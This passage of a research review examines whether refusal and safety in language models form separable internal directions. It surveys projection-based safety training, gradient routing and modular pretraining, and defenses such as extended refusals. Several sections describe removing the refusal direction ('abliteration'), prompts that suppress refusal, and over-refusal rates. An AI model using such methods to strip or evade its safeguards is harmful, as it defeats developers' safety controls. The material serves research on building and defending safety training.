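| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: mistaken refusals | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: mistaken refusals | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
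| Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference training | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training reduced harmful answers the most in every model, but its larger share of safety data could explain some of that advantage. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The preference run used 11,179 prompts from the safety source, because each example needed both a better and a worse answer.

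All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different direction. In every model, plain fine-tuning and preference training produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from fine-tuning with reasoning. The cosine similarity between those two directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's late layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning makes a model compute refusal differently.

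Another explanation is that the models trained on reasoning write out their steps before they answer. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or comply, so activations there could differ even if the eventual decision works in the same way. The study also used a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much of the divergence comes from the method rather than from chance.

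The parts of the network responsible for refusal also depended on the base model. In Llama, a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, while an MLP layer had the largest effect after fine-tuning with reasoning. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects regardless of the training method.

The base model mattered even more when Nguyen and colleagues tested whether refusal was separable from capability. They pushed activations towards refusal and measured accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions, and accuracy collapsed in Llama.

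| Strength of the push (Llama) | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma's accuracy barely changed, staying at 53 to 55% after plain fine-tuning, 40 to 44% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 45 to 47% after preference training. Qwen was in between. Its accuracy was stable when the researchers intervened at some layers and collapsed when they intervened at others.

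Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and capability overlap in Llama and are perpendicular in Gemma. But Llama's collapse is weak evidence of overlap. Guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, and Llama started only slightly above that. A score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers, which a strong enough push in almost any direction could cause. A push of the same nominal strength may also disturb one model much more than another. Still, Llama collapsed and Gemma did not under all three training methods, so the training method cannot explain the difference.

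The paper's broadest claim is that three desirable properties of refusal trade off against each other. Nguyen and colleagues want refusal to be distributed, so that it does not depend on a few fragile components; separable, so that strengthening it does not reduce capability; and locally correctable, so that small edits can fix mistakes. None of the three methods achieved all three properties. After preference training, for example, Gemma had distributed refusal, but changing one attention head damaged the model instead of correcting its mistaken refusals.

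Distributed refusal plausibly conflicts with local correction, since a behaviour that many components share is hard to change by editing one of them. The case for a conflict among all three properties is weaker. The paper counts mistaken refusals against the separability of preference training, but its stated test was whether knowledge scores held steady under steering, and Gemma's did. It also objects to fine-tuning with reasoning partly because the extra text makes answers more expensive, but cost is not one of the three properties. Three methods failed to combine the properties in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, but another method might succeed.

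### Why existing models cannot settle the cause

Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues compared a model trained on one objective with a model trained on several from the same starting point. Every version that Nguyen and colleagues trained learned to answer requests and to refuse them. The Olmo checkpoints accumulate objectives with each stage, and commercial chat models combine objectives in proportions that outsiders usually cannot see. A separate refusal direction in such a model could arise because refusal conflicts with answering, because the safety prompts use distinctive words, or because any narrow training changes the model in a distinct way.

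Even when the mixture is known, the objectives may not get equal effective training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, with a weight for each aim in the reward. Some aims stopped improving early but kept the same share of the reward. If safety is easier to learn than mathematics, a joint run could leave a small, concentrated safety change because the model finished learning it sooner.

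The experiments that failed to find a safety subspace in weight updates do not settle the question either, because they compared updates from different runs and did not test whether joint training would have made the updates more separate.

### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to the decisive experiment, which would train copies of one language model on the same objectives separately, together and in sequence, then examine the internal representations of each resulting model.

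| Study | Singly | Jointly | In sequence | Looks inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only in tiny networks |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but in reward models |
| Orgad and colleagues | No | Mixed data throughout | One order | Yes |

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is the closest match in training design. Plaut trained four open models to carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety meant avoiding harmful side effects, such as deleting important files, and seldom required the model to refuse. Each model received preference training in five setups: safety alone, helpfulness alone, both at once, safety then helpfulness, and helpfulness then safety.

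Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived later helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The average was 84%, so later helpfulness training undid little. Yet across all the training schedules, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. The result of joint training fell on the same line. The training data did not make this tradeoff inevitable, because its safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated and some examples scored well on both.

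Safety and helpfulness were entangled in these models by the functional definition, and joint training did not separate them. But the two scores may partly reflect a single choice between acting immediately and checking first. Plaut measured only behaviour, so the study cannot show whether the order of training changed the models' internal directions.

Results also vary with the data, so an experiment with one dataset could give a misleading answer. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied preference training to pairs of objectives in both orders, using four datasets. With one safety dataset, moving between safety and helpfulness training caused partial losses. With another, which had a stronger safety signal, harmlessness stayed stable. Training on instruction-following and honesty helped both objectives.

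A full test would train one copy of the same checkpoint on each of the three objectives alone, using equal amounts of data. It would also include one run on each of the three pairs of objectives together, one run on all three together, and six runs on all three in sequence, one for each order. That makes 13 runs, or 39 with three random seeds each. Researchers would measure the overlap between the resulting directions, then remove each direction and test all three behaviours.

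The most informative comparison would be between the joint model and one made by adding together the weight updates from the three single-objective runs. Both would include training on all three objectives, but the objectives could influence each other only in the joint run. If the joint model separated the behaviours more cleanly, joint training would be a cause of the separation. If both models separated them equally well, the data for each objective would be a more likely explanation.

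Two more joint training runs could test the interference argument. One would include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, and the other would use unrelated harmless requests instead. If conflict causes the separation, the first run should produce a more distinct direction for harm.

Much of the material already exists, since the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the training data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for Olmo 3. Goodfire has already rerun the preference stage of OLMo 2 with 30,000 of the training pairs removed or reversed, which shows that outside researchers can repeat a whole stage with altered data. The model would need to be fairly large, since the Qwen results suggest that a 1.5-billion-parameter model might show no separation under any schedule.

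## Training methods that impose separation

Developers can change a model's training to separate safety from capability, even if ordinary training would not produce a distinct safety subspace. They usually try this to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that often follows safety training.

### Keeping new training perpendicular to old skills

In most of these methods, the developer first runs the model on a small sample of general data to estimate which directions matter for general ability. During safety training, the developer subtracts the part of each update that lies along those directions and applies the rest. Some methods instead protect safety while the model learns something else.

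Let *g* be the gradient of the safety loss, *c* the gradient of the loss on general tasks, and *P* the projection onto the protected subspace. The two objectives affect each other through the cross-term, *c* · *g*. After a small step of size η that uses only the remainder, *g* − *Pg*, the general loss changes by about

−η *c* · (*g* − *Pg*) = 0, if *c* lies inside the protected subspace

−η *c* · (*g* − *Pg*) = −η (*c* − *Pc*) · *g*, if part of *c* lies outside it

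Suppose the safety gradient *g* is (3, 4) and the general-loss gradient *c* is (−0.8, −0.6). An ordinary safety step with learning rate η raises the general loss by 4.8η. If the developer protects the direction (1, 0), which is 37 degrees from the line along *c*, projection leaves (0, 4) and the general loss still rises by 2.4η. Protecting *c* itself prevents the increase, but leaves only 8% of the safety gradient's squared length because the two gradients are almost opposite. Projection can therefore separate even heavily entangled objectives, unless their gradients are exactly parallel, but safety training then progresses more slowly.

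The variants differ in what they protect and how they find it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NSPO, the method named in its title. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced orthogonal gradient projection for safety training. Both methods protect general capability. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects the preferences that a model learned earlier. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) confines safety training to a small add-on and does not estimate a protected subspace.

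| Method | What it protects | How it finds the directions | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPO | General capability | Activations on 1,000 general examples | Reinforcement learning for safety |
| Orthogonal gradient projection | Chosen general capabilities | Loss gradients on up to 200 examples per capability, recomputed during training | Fine-tuning and preference optimisation for safety |
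| OrthAlign | Earlier preferences, such as harmlessness | The strongest directions of the earlier weight update | Training on the next preference |
| Low-rank safety adapters | The original weights, which stay frozen | No estimate | Safety training, limited to a few directions per weight table |

### Protecting the directions that general text uses

NSPO works on one weight matrix, *W*, at a time. The columns of *K* are the activations that enter *W* when the model processes general data, one per token. A safety update Δ changes the matrix's outputs from *WK* to *WK* + Δ*K*. If Δ*K* = 0, the outputs stay the same, and so does everything that later layers compute from them. Niu and colleagues call the set of such updates the null space of *K*.

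The guarantee is exact for the sampled tokens, but only if their activations leave some directions completely unused. A sample of 1,000 examples contains far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so it probably uses every direction at least slightly. NSPO treats directions with very little energy as unused, but these can still matter, so the protection is approximate.

Niu and colleagues drew their general sample from common-sense, mathematics and coding data. They then trained two chat models with reinforcement learning, using a content-safety classifier for the reward, and compared the results with those of eight other methods. The table includes the two strongest competitors: BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, and W-DOOR. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and their figures give the share of requests that received harmful answers. AlpacaEval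 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary instructions over a reference model's.

| Model | Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before training | 7.5% | 34.2% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| | BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 97.2% |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8% | 30.5% | 62.5% | 71.1% | 91.6% |
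| | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before training | 13.8% | 41.9% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| | BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 71.7% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 70.3% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

These methods differ in more than the projection, so it is fairer to compare NSPO with the same reinforcement learning without the projection. Without any constraint, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. Adding the standard penalty for drifting from the original model preserved that ability but led to much smaller safety gains. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability, which is good evidence that the projection itself helps.

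Another of Niu and colleagues' experiments suggests that safety and capability still rely on some of the same directions. When they increased the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe. A larger sample protects more of the directions that general tasks use, which leaves a smaller null space for safety training. If safety training needed only directions that general tasks don't use, this should have reduced safety very little.

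### Protecting chosen skills through their gradients

Orthogonal gradient projection protects directions in the space of all the model's weights. Sun and colleagues compute one loss gradient for each capability they want to keep. Their preference-optimisation experiments use two gradients, for helpfulness and truthfulness, so the method removes only two directions from a space with billions of dimensions.

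The table gives results for models that went through safety fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, and SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
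| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| | Standard | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| | Standard, with general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| | With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| | Standard | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| | Standard, with general data mixed in | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 4.1 | 66.7 |
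| | With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

In Qwen, projection preserved almost all of the model's instruction-following ability and reduced safety only slightly. In Llama, it prevented 60% of the loss on IFEval but reduced safety by 5 points on one test and 14 on the other.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain across ten benchmarks, which projection raised from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama. This average overstates the improvement because it uses relative changes, which give great weight to SimpleQA, where both models started below 4%. When the average is recalculated from the published scores without SimpleQA, projection raises the gain only from 47.1% to 48.5% in Qwen and lowers it from 31.4% to 28.6% in Llama. The IFEval scores are much better evidence for the method than the average gains.

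The method protects only what the developer thinks to include. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with preference optimisation alone and protected only the helpfulness direction, its SimpleQA score fell to 1.9%. Protecting the truthfulness direction kept the score at 3.2%. The directions also move during training, which suggests that general ability does not occupy a fixed compartment. The score fell to 1.5% when they estimated the subspace once at the start, compared with 3.4% when they re-estimated it every five steps.

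### Protecting one preference from the next

Lin and colleagues train a model on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. After the first stage, they split the weight update into components and treat the strongest directions as the ones that matter for harmlessness. They confine the next stage to the weaker directions. To decide how many directions the next stage can use, they strengthen the weakest ones and measure how much the model's reward on safety prompts changes. They allow as many as they can while keeping that change within a set limit.

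The table shows one of two sets of results measured after all three stages. Harmlessness is the share of harmful requests handled safely, helpfulness is a win rate against another model's answers, and truthfulness is a score on TruthfulQA. KnOTS is a method for merging separately trained models.

| Model | Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before preference training | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
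| | Ordinary preference optimisation | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| | KnOTS | 87.1 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Before preference training | 20.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 |
| | Ordinary preference optimisation | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| | KnOTS | 75.3 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

OrthAlign kept the models far more harmless than ordinary preference optimisation did, but lowered their helpfulness by 4 to 6 points. The comparison doesn't cover mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so it shows separation between preferences but not between safety and capability.

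The boundary between protected and free directions is also gradual. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of free directions from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, so directions that were weak in the first update still mattered for safety. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't fully cover this problem because it applies to the directions along which the safety score is most sensitive, while the method protects the strongest directions of the weight update, which may differ.

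### Confining safety to a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, called an adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so it can add only a few directions. Mou and colleagues used eight in most of their experiments. They trained adapters on 4,000 pairs of a jailbreak prompt and a safe response, with no general data. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same pairs, with and without 12,000 general examples.

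| Model | Training | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | MMLU | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | All weights, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | All weights, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | All weights, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
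| | All weights, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Before | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| | All weights, safety data only | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| | All weights, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The adapters gave the best balance. Some of the difference comes from over-refusal, since Mou and colleagues found that models with all their weights trained on safety data often refused harmless questions. A model that refuses an exam question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly.

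Mou and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry of the updates. They took the eight main input directions of each safety update and of the original weights, and recorded the largest dot product between the two sets. It was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training. But random directions would overlap about as little as the adapters did, since in 4,096 dimensions the largest of the thousands of dot products involved would reach about 0.06 by chance. The measure also leaves out thousands of weaker directions in the original weights, which probably contribute to general ability too.

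The best evidence that safety training is distinctive comes from a comparison with other subjects. Mou and colleagues trained adapters for finance and for code on Llama 3.1 8B, using 4,000 examples each. Both adapters overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did and reduced general performance more. However, the comparison covers only one model, and learning to refuse may simply be a smaller change than learning to answer questions about finance.

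Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about ordinary adapters. They argue that these adapters fall short on safety because safety directions are mixed with those for unrelated concepts. They instead start the adapter in a subspace built from sparse-autoencoder features that differ between safe and unsafe answers. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the rate of safe answers from 92.4% with an ordinary adapter to 99.6%, and the capability score from 0.350 to 0.404. Wang and colleagues taught base models to refuse, while Mou and colleagues extended refusal in models that already had it, which may be easier for a small adapter.

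In Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues got safe answers 96.8% of the time when they only started the adapter in the safety subspace, and 95.2% of the time when they also penalised activity outside it. The subspace was a useful starting point, but the best solution lay partly outside it.

### Whether the methods reveal a natural subspace

Good scores on these benchmarks show that interference fell, but not that safety already had its own subspace, because projection can separate almost any two objectives with some loss of learning speed.

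Training can also reduce interference without any geometric constraint. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to teach a model something new without weakening its alignment. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice while trying to keep it well behaved on other topics, using about 300 examples of good conduct. In the other, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Because users in the training data proposed only correct answers, the model also became more likely to agree with wrong ones.

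O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter perpendicular to one for aligned behaviour, performed so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off their plots. In the medical experiment, the best methods were preference optimisation and a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the examples of good conduct, neither of which restricts the directions of the update. Gradient projection gave the best balance in the mathematics experiment, but the error bars were wide, with only six training runs per method.

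The output penalty worked for Azarbal and colleagues, but Niu and colleagues found that a similar penalty weakened safety training. The results probably differ because the studies applied the penalty to different examples. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, it held the model to its old behaviour on the same prompts that were supposed to make it safer. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate examples where the old behaviour was already good.

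A more basic objection to methods that take a safety subspace from an alignment update is that the main directions of such updates serve learning in general, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. Azarbal and colleagues found that Safe LoRA, which projects new adapters onto a subspace computed from the alignment update, did poorly in both of their experiments. They suggest that this update captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, because post-training probably makes models more sycophantic. The same objection applies to OrthAlign. If the directions it protects are general-purpose, protecting them would hold back new learning of any kind, which would fit its lower helpfulness scores.

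NSPO and orthogonal gradient projection estimate capability directions, so they do not need to locate safety in the model. Safety training can use whatever directions remain, even if they have no special connection with safety. This reasoning supports the methods, but not the claim that safety has its own place in the model. It also depends on the reference data covering every ability worth keeping.

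Researchers could test whether safety is naturally separate from existing abilities by measuring how much of the safety gradient remains after the projection, then doing the same for an unrelated new skill, such as an unfamiliar language. If a much larger share of the safety gradient remained, safety would be unusually separate from existing abilities. If the shares were similar, the separation would come from the method.

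### Gradient routing

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store something it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights learn from which data. The whole network still helps predict every token, but updates from selected data reach only a chosen region. Developers can delete that region after training.

Routing what a model learns from a few examples to one part of the network can also concentrate related material there. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined the learning from one token, "California", to a single dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although only "California" had been routed there. The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once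 a region contains a useful feature, the network uses it for related text, which reduces the training pressure to learn the feature again elsewhere.

The separation was less clean in a test on virology. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "DNA", to a small group of neurons. Deleting these neurons at first damaged predictions of ordinary web text more than predictions of bioweapons-related text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two bioweapons-related examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on bioweapons-related text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

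### Modules for dangerous knowledge

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient routing into a pretraining method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM targets dual-use knowledge, which can be used for both good and harm. The work was done at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which has not used the method in its production models.

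GRAM adds a small module to every MLP step for each kind of knowledge the developer wants to control. If *E*₁ is the general MLP and the other *E*'s are the modules, the output is

*h*(out) = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *mₙEₙ*(*h*)

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology text, the general weights and the virology module both help with the prediction. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from only some of it. On general text, the training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.

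GRAM's modules have separate weights but all write to the same residual stream. GRAM is therefore designed to produce functional separation directly, without forcing the modules' outputs to be perpendicular.

The baseline is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the unwanted data. Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

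The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters, trained on two million children's stories. The stories covered 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The ratio for topics whose modules were left on averaged 0.95 for the GRAM model and 0.96 for filtered models, and the general ratios were 0.94 and 0.96. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with their module off and 0.65 in a model trained without them. A single GRAM model could thus replace five filtered ones.

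The second experiment used larger, more realistic data and models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to matching data filtering on general text, retained areas and removed areas, with a fifth of the training compute. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens from a removed area. GRAM's removal withstood this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method applied after ordinary training lost most of its effect.

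Roland and colleagues got nearly as good results with a simpler method, pretraining a model only on general data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each area. GRAM did better when several areas were on at once, because combining adapters worsened performance. It also worked better with poor labels. When half the training data had no label, the ratio for removed areas was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Those two methods treat unlabelled virology text as general text, whereas GRAM's virology module can absorb much of it.

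The separation became stronger with scale. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, kept virology on and removed the other areas. As the models grew, their ratios to an ordinary model of the same size fell on the removed areas, while their general performance stayed close to that of ordinary models. GRAM, adapters and filtering all followed this trend, although each method had only one run at the two largest sizes. In absolute terms, however, Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

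GRAM cannot cleanly remove a dangerous ability that depends on knowledge the developer wants to keep, such as general biology. It also separates areas of knowledge from each other, not refusal or instruction-following from capability. Roland and colleagues tested only how well the models predict text. They don't yet know whether instruction training and reinforcement learning would preserve or weaken the boundaries between modules.

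## Why separable behaviours are easier both to read and to remove

Separability makes a behaviour easier to study and correct, and also easier to remove. The argument for this has four steps:

1. If a behaviour has its own direction, activations lie further along that direction when the behaviour is about to occur than when it is not.
2. A probe detects the behaviour by measuring how far an activation lies along the direction.
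3. Ablation removes the behaviour by deleting the activation's component along the same direction.
4. The more cleanly the direction separates this behaviour from others, the more accurate the probe is and the fewer side effects ablation has.

Refusal fits this argument well in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. But step 3 depends on two assumptions that can fail: that the direction a probe reads is the one that causes the behaviour, and that the model has no other way to produce it.

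### Directions that reveal a behaviour without causing it

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is a refusal signal, *s*, plus some noise, *n*, that depends on the topic. The second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly *s*, so the best probe uses the direction (1, −1), scaled to length one. Deleting that direction from the activation (*s* + *n*, *n*) leaves

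(*s*/2 + *n*, *s*/2 + *n*)

If a later layer computes whether to refuse from the first number, it still receives half of the signal. The direction (1, 0) is a worse probe because it picks up the noise, but deleting that direction leaves (0, *n*), so the later layer receives no signal. If the noise has the same average for harmful and harmless prompts, (1, 0) is also the direction between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt.

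Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions, from the plain difference between two averages to a version corrected for noise, as the best probe in the example is. They scored each direction on how well it detected a concept and on how strongly adding it changed the model's output. To make the second score fair, they compared directions when their side effects on unrelated text were equal.

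For truthfulness and positive sentiment, the best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference between averages. But adding the best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as adding the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B for conflicting instructions, such as requests for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the examples had a steering score of 0.156, while an average of four probes, one for each conflict, reached 0.530.

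Both studies added directions instead of removing them, and neither covered refusal. Brugere and colleagues ran a small removal test on refusal in Llama 3.2 1B. The best linear separator and the difference between averages both distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Removing the difference between averages raised the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0.08 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but removing the best separator raised it only to 0.40. The best separator also distinguished the prompts at the model's first layer, before any decision to refuse could have formed, so it probably tracks the prompt's words and topic.

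In practice, the difference between the best probe and the most effective direction gives little protection against removal. The best probe still had about two-thirds of the effect of the most effective direction, which is also easier to compute from the same prompts.

### Behaviours that survive the loss of a direction

A behaviour can also be easy to read and hard to remove. Suppose a model has four refusal signals in perpendicular directions, and each responds to a different kind of harmful request. A prompt of the first kind has the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), and harmless prompts have zeros throughout. The average harmful prompt is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives the refusal direction (½, ½, ½, ½). Every harmful prompt reads 0.5 along this direction and every harmless one reads 0, so a probe makes no mistakes. But deleting the direction from the first prompt leaves

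(¾, −¼, −¼, −¼)

Three-quarters of its signal survives. Removing refusal completely would mean finding and deleting all four directions.

Extra copies of a signal protect a behaviour from removal only when the copies respond to different prompts, or when later layers can compute the signal again. If four copies of a harmfulness signal always rise and fall together, every harmful prompt produces the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), and deleting the single direction (½, ½, ½, ½) removes all four copies.

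Ordinary chat models seem to lack useful redundancy of this kind. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that earlier studies found several refusal directions in the same model, but removing one is usually enough to stop the model from refusing. In their tests on four chat models, removing one direction led to harmful answers 52 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. They call such models fail-open because they comply when one part fails.

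### Who benefits depends on who holds the weights

A developer can make a model safer by removing a dangerous skill, but this is practical only if useful skills don't depend on it. Pruning a tiny share of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in several chat models, and GRAM lets a developer switch off a module for a subject such as virology. Refusal can also be removed this way, which makes a model less safe. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) report in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that public sites already host thousands of models with refusal removed.

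| | The developer keeps the weights | The developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is separable | The developer can monitor refusal and correct mistakes. Users can weaken it only through prompts. | Outside researchers can study refusal, and anyone can remove it. |
| A dangerous skill is separable | The developer can switch the skill off for most users and leave it on for approved ones. | The developer can delete the skill before release. Others would have to train it back in. |

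Brugere and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model can also filter requests, limit use, monitor conversations and withdraw access. Someone who downloads the weights avoids all these controls and has unlimited time to experiment.

A concentrated refusal mechanism is still vulnerable even when the model's weights are closed. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of adversarial prompt, and all of them weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. A user may therefore be able to suppress a model's refusals without editing its weights. Someone who steals the weights could also edit them directly.

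A developer who plans to release a model would ideally make its dangerous skills separable and its refusals entangled with ordinary usefulness. The developer could then delete the skills before release with little damage to the model's usefulness, while anyone who removed the refusals afterwards would damage it a lot. These aims don't conflict in principle, because they concern different behaviours. Extended refusals, fail-closed alignment and INSEP are attempts to make refusal harder to remove.

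### Extended refusals

Most chat models refuse in one or two stock sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for removing the refusal direction.) The researchers therefore trained models to give longer refusals. They had GPT-4o answer 4,289 harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They then added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture.

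They then removed one direction from each model, choosing the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The last column of the table gives the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

| Model | Refusals | Refused before removal | Refused after removal | Coherent after removal | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | −0.7 |
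| | Extended | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | −4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | −1.6 |
| | Extended | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | −1.3 |
| | Extended | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | −5.2 |

Removal lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 points in the models with extended refusals. It also did more damage to the models with extended refusals, as all three became less coherent and perplexity in the smallest rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more intertwined with general ability. The MMLU scores support this in two of the models, but Qwen 2.5 3B lost less general knowledge with extended refusals than with ordinary ones.

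The refusal scores may be somewhat too high. A judge model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, so an answer that gave the neutral overview but left out the refusal could have counted as a refusal. The experiment also removed only one direction at a time, so it did not test whether removing several together would succeed.

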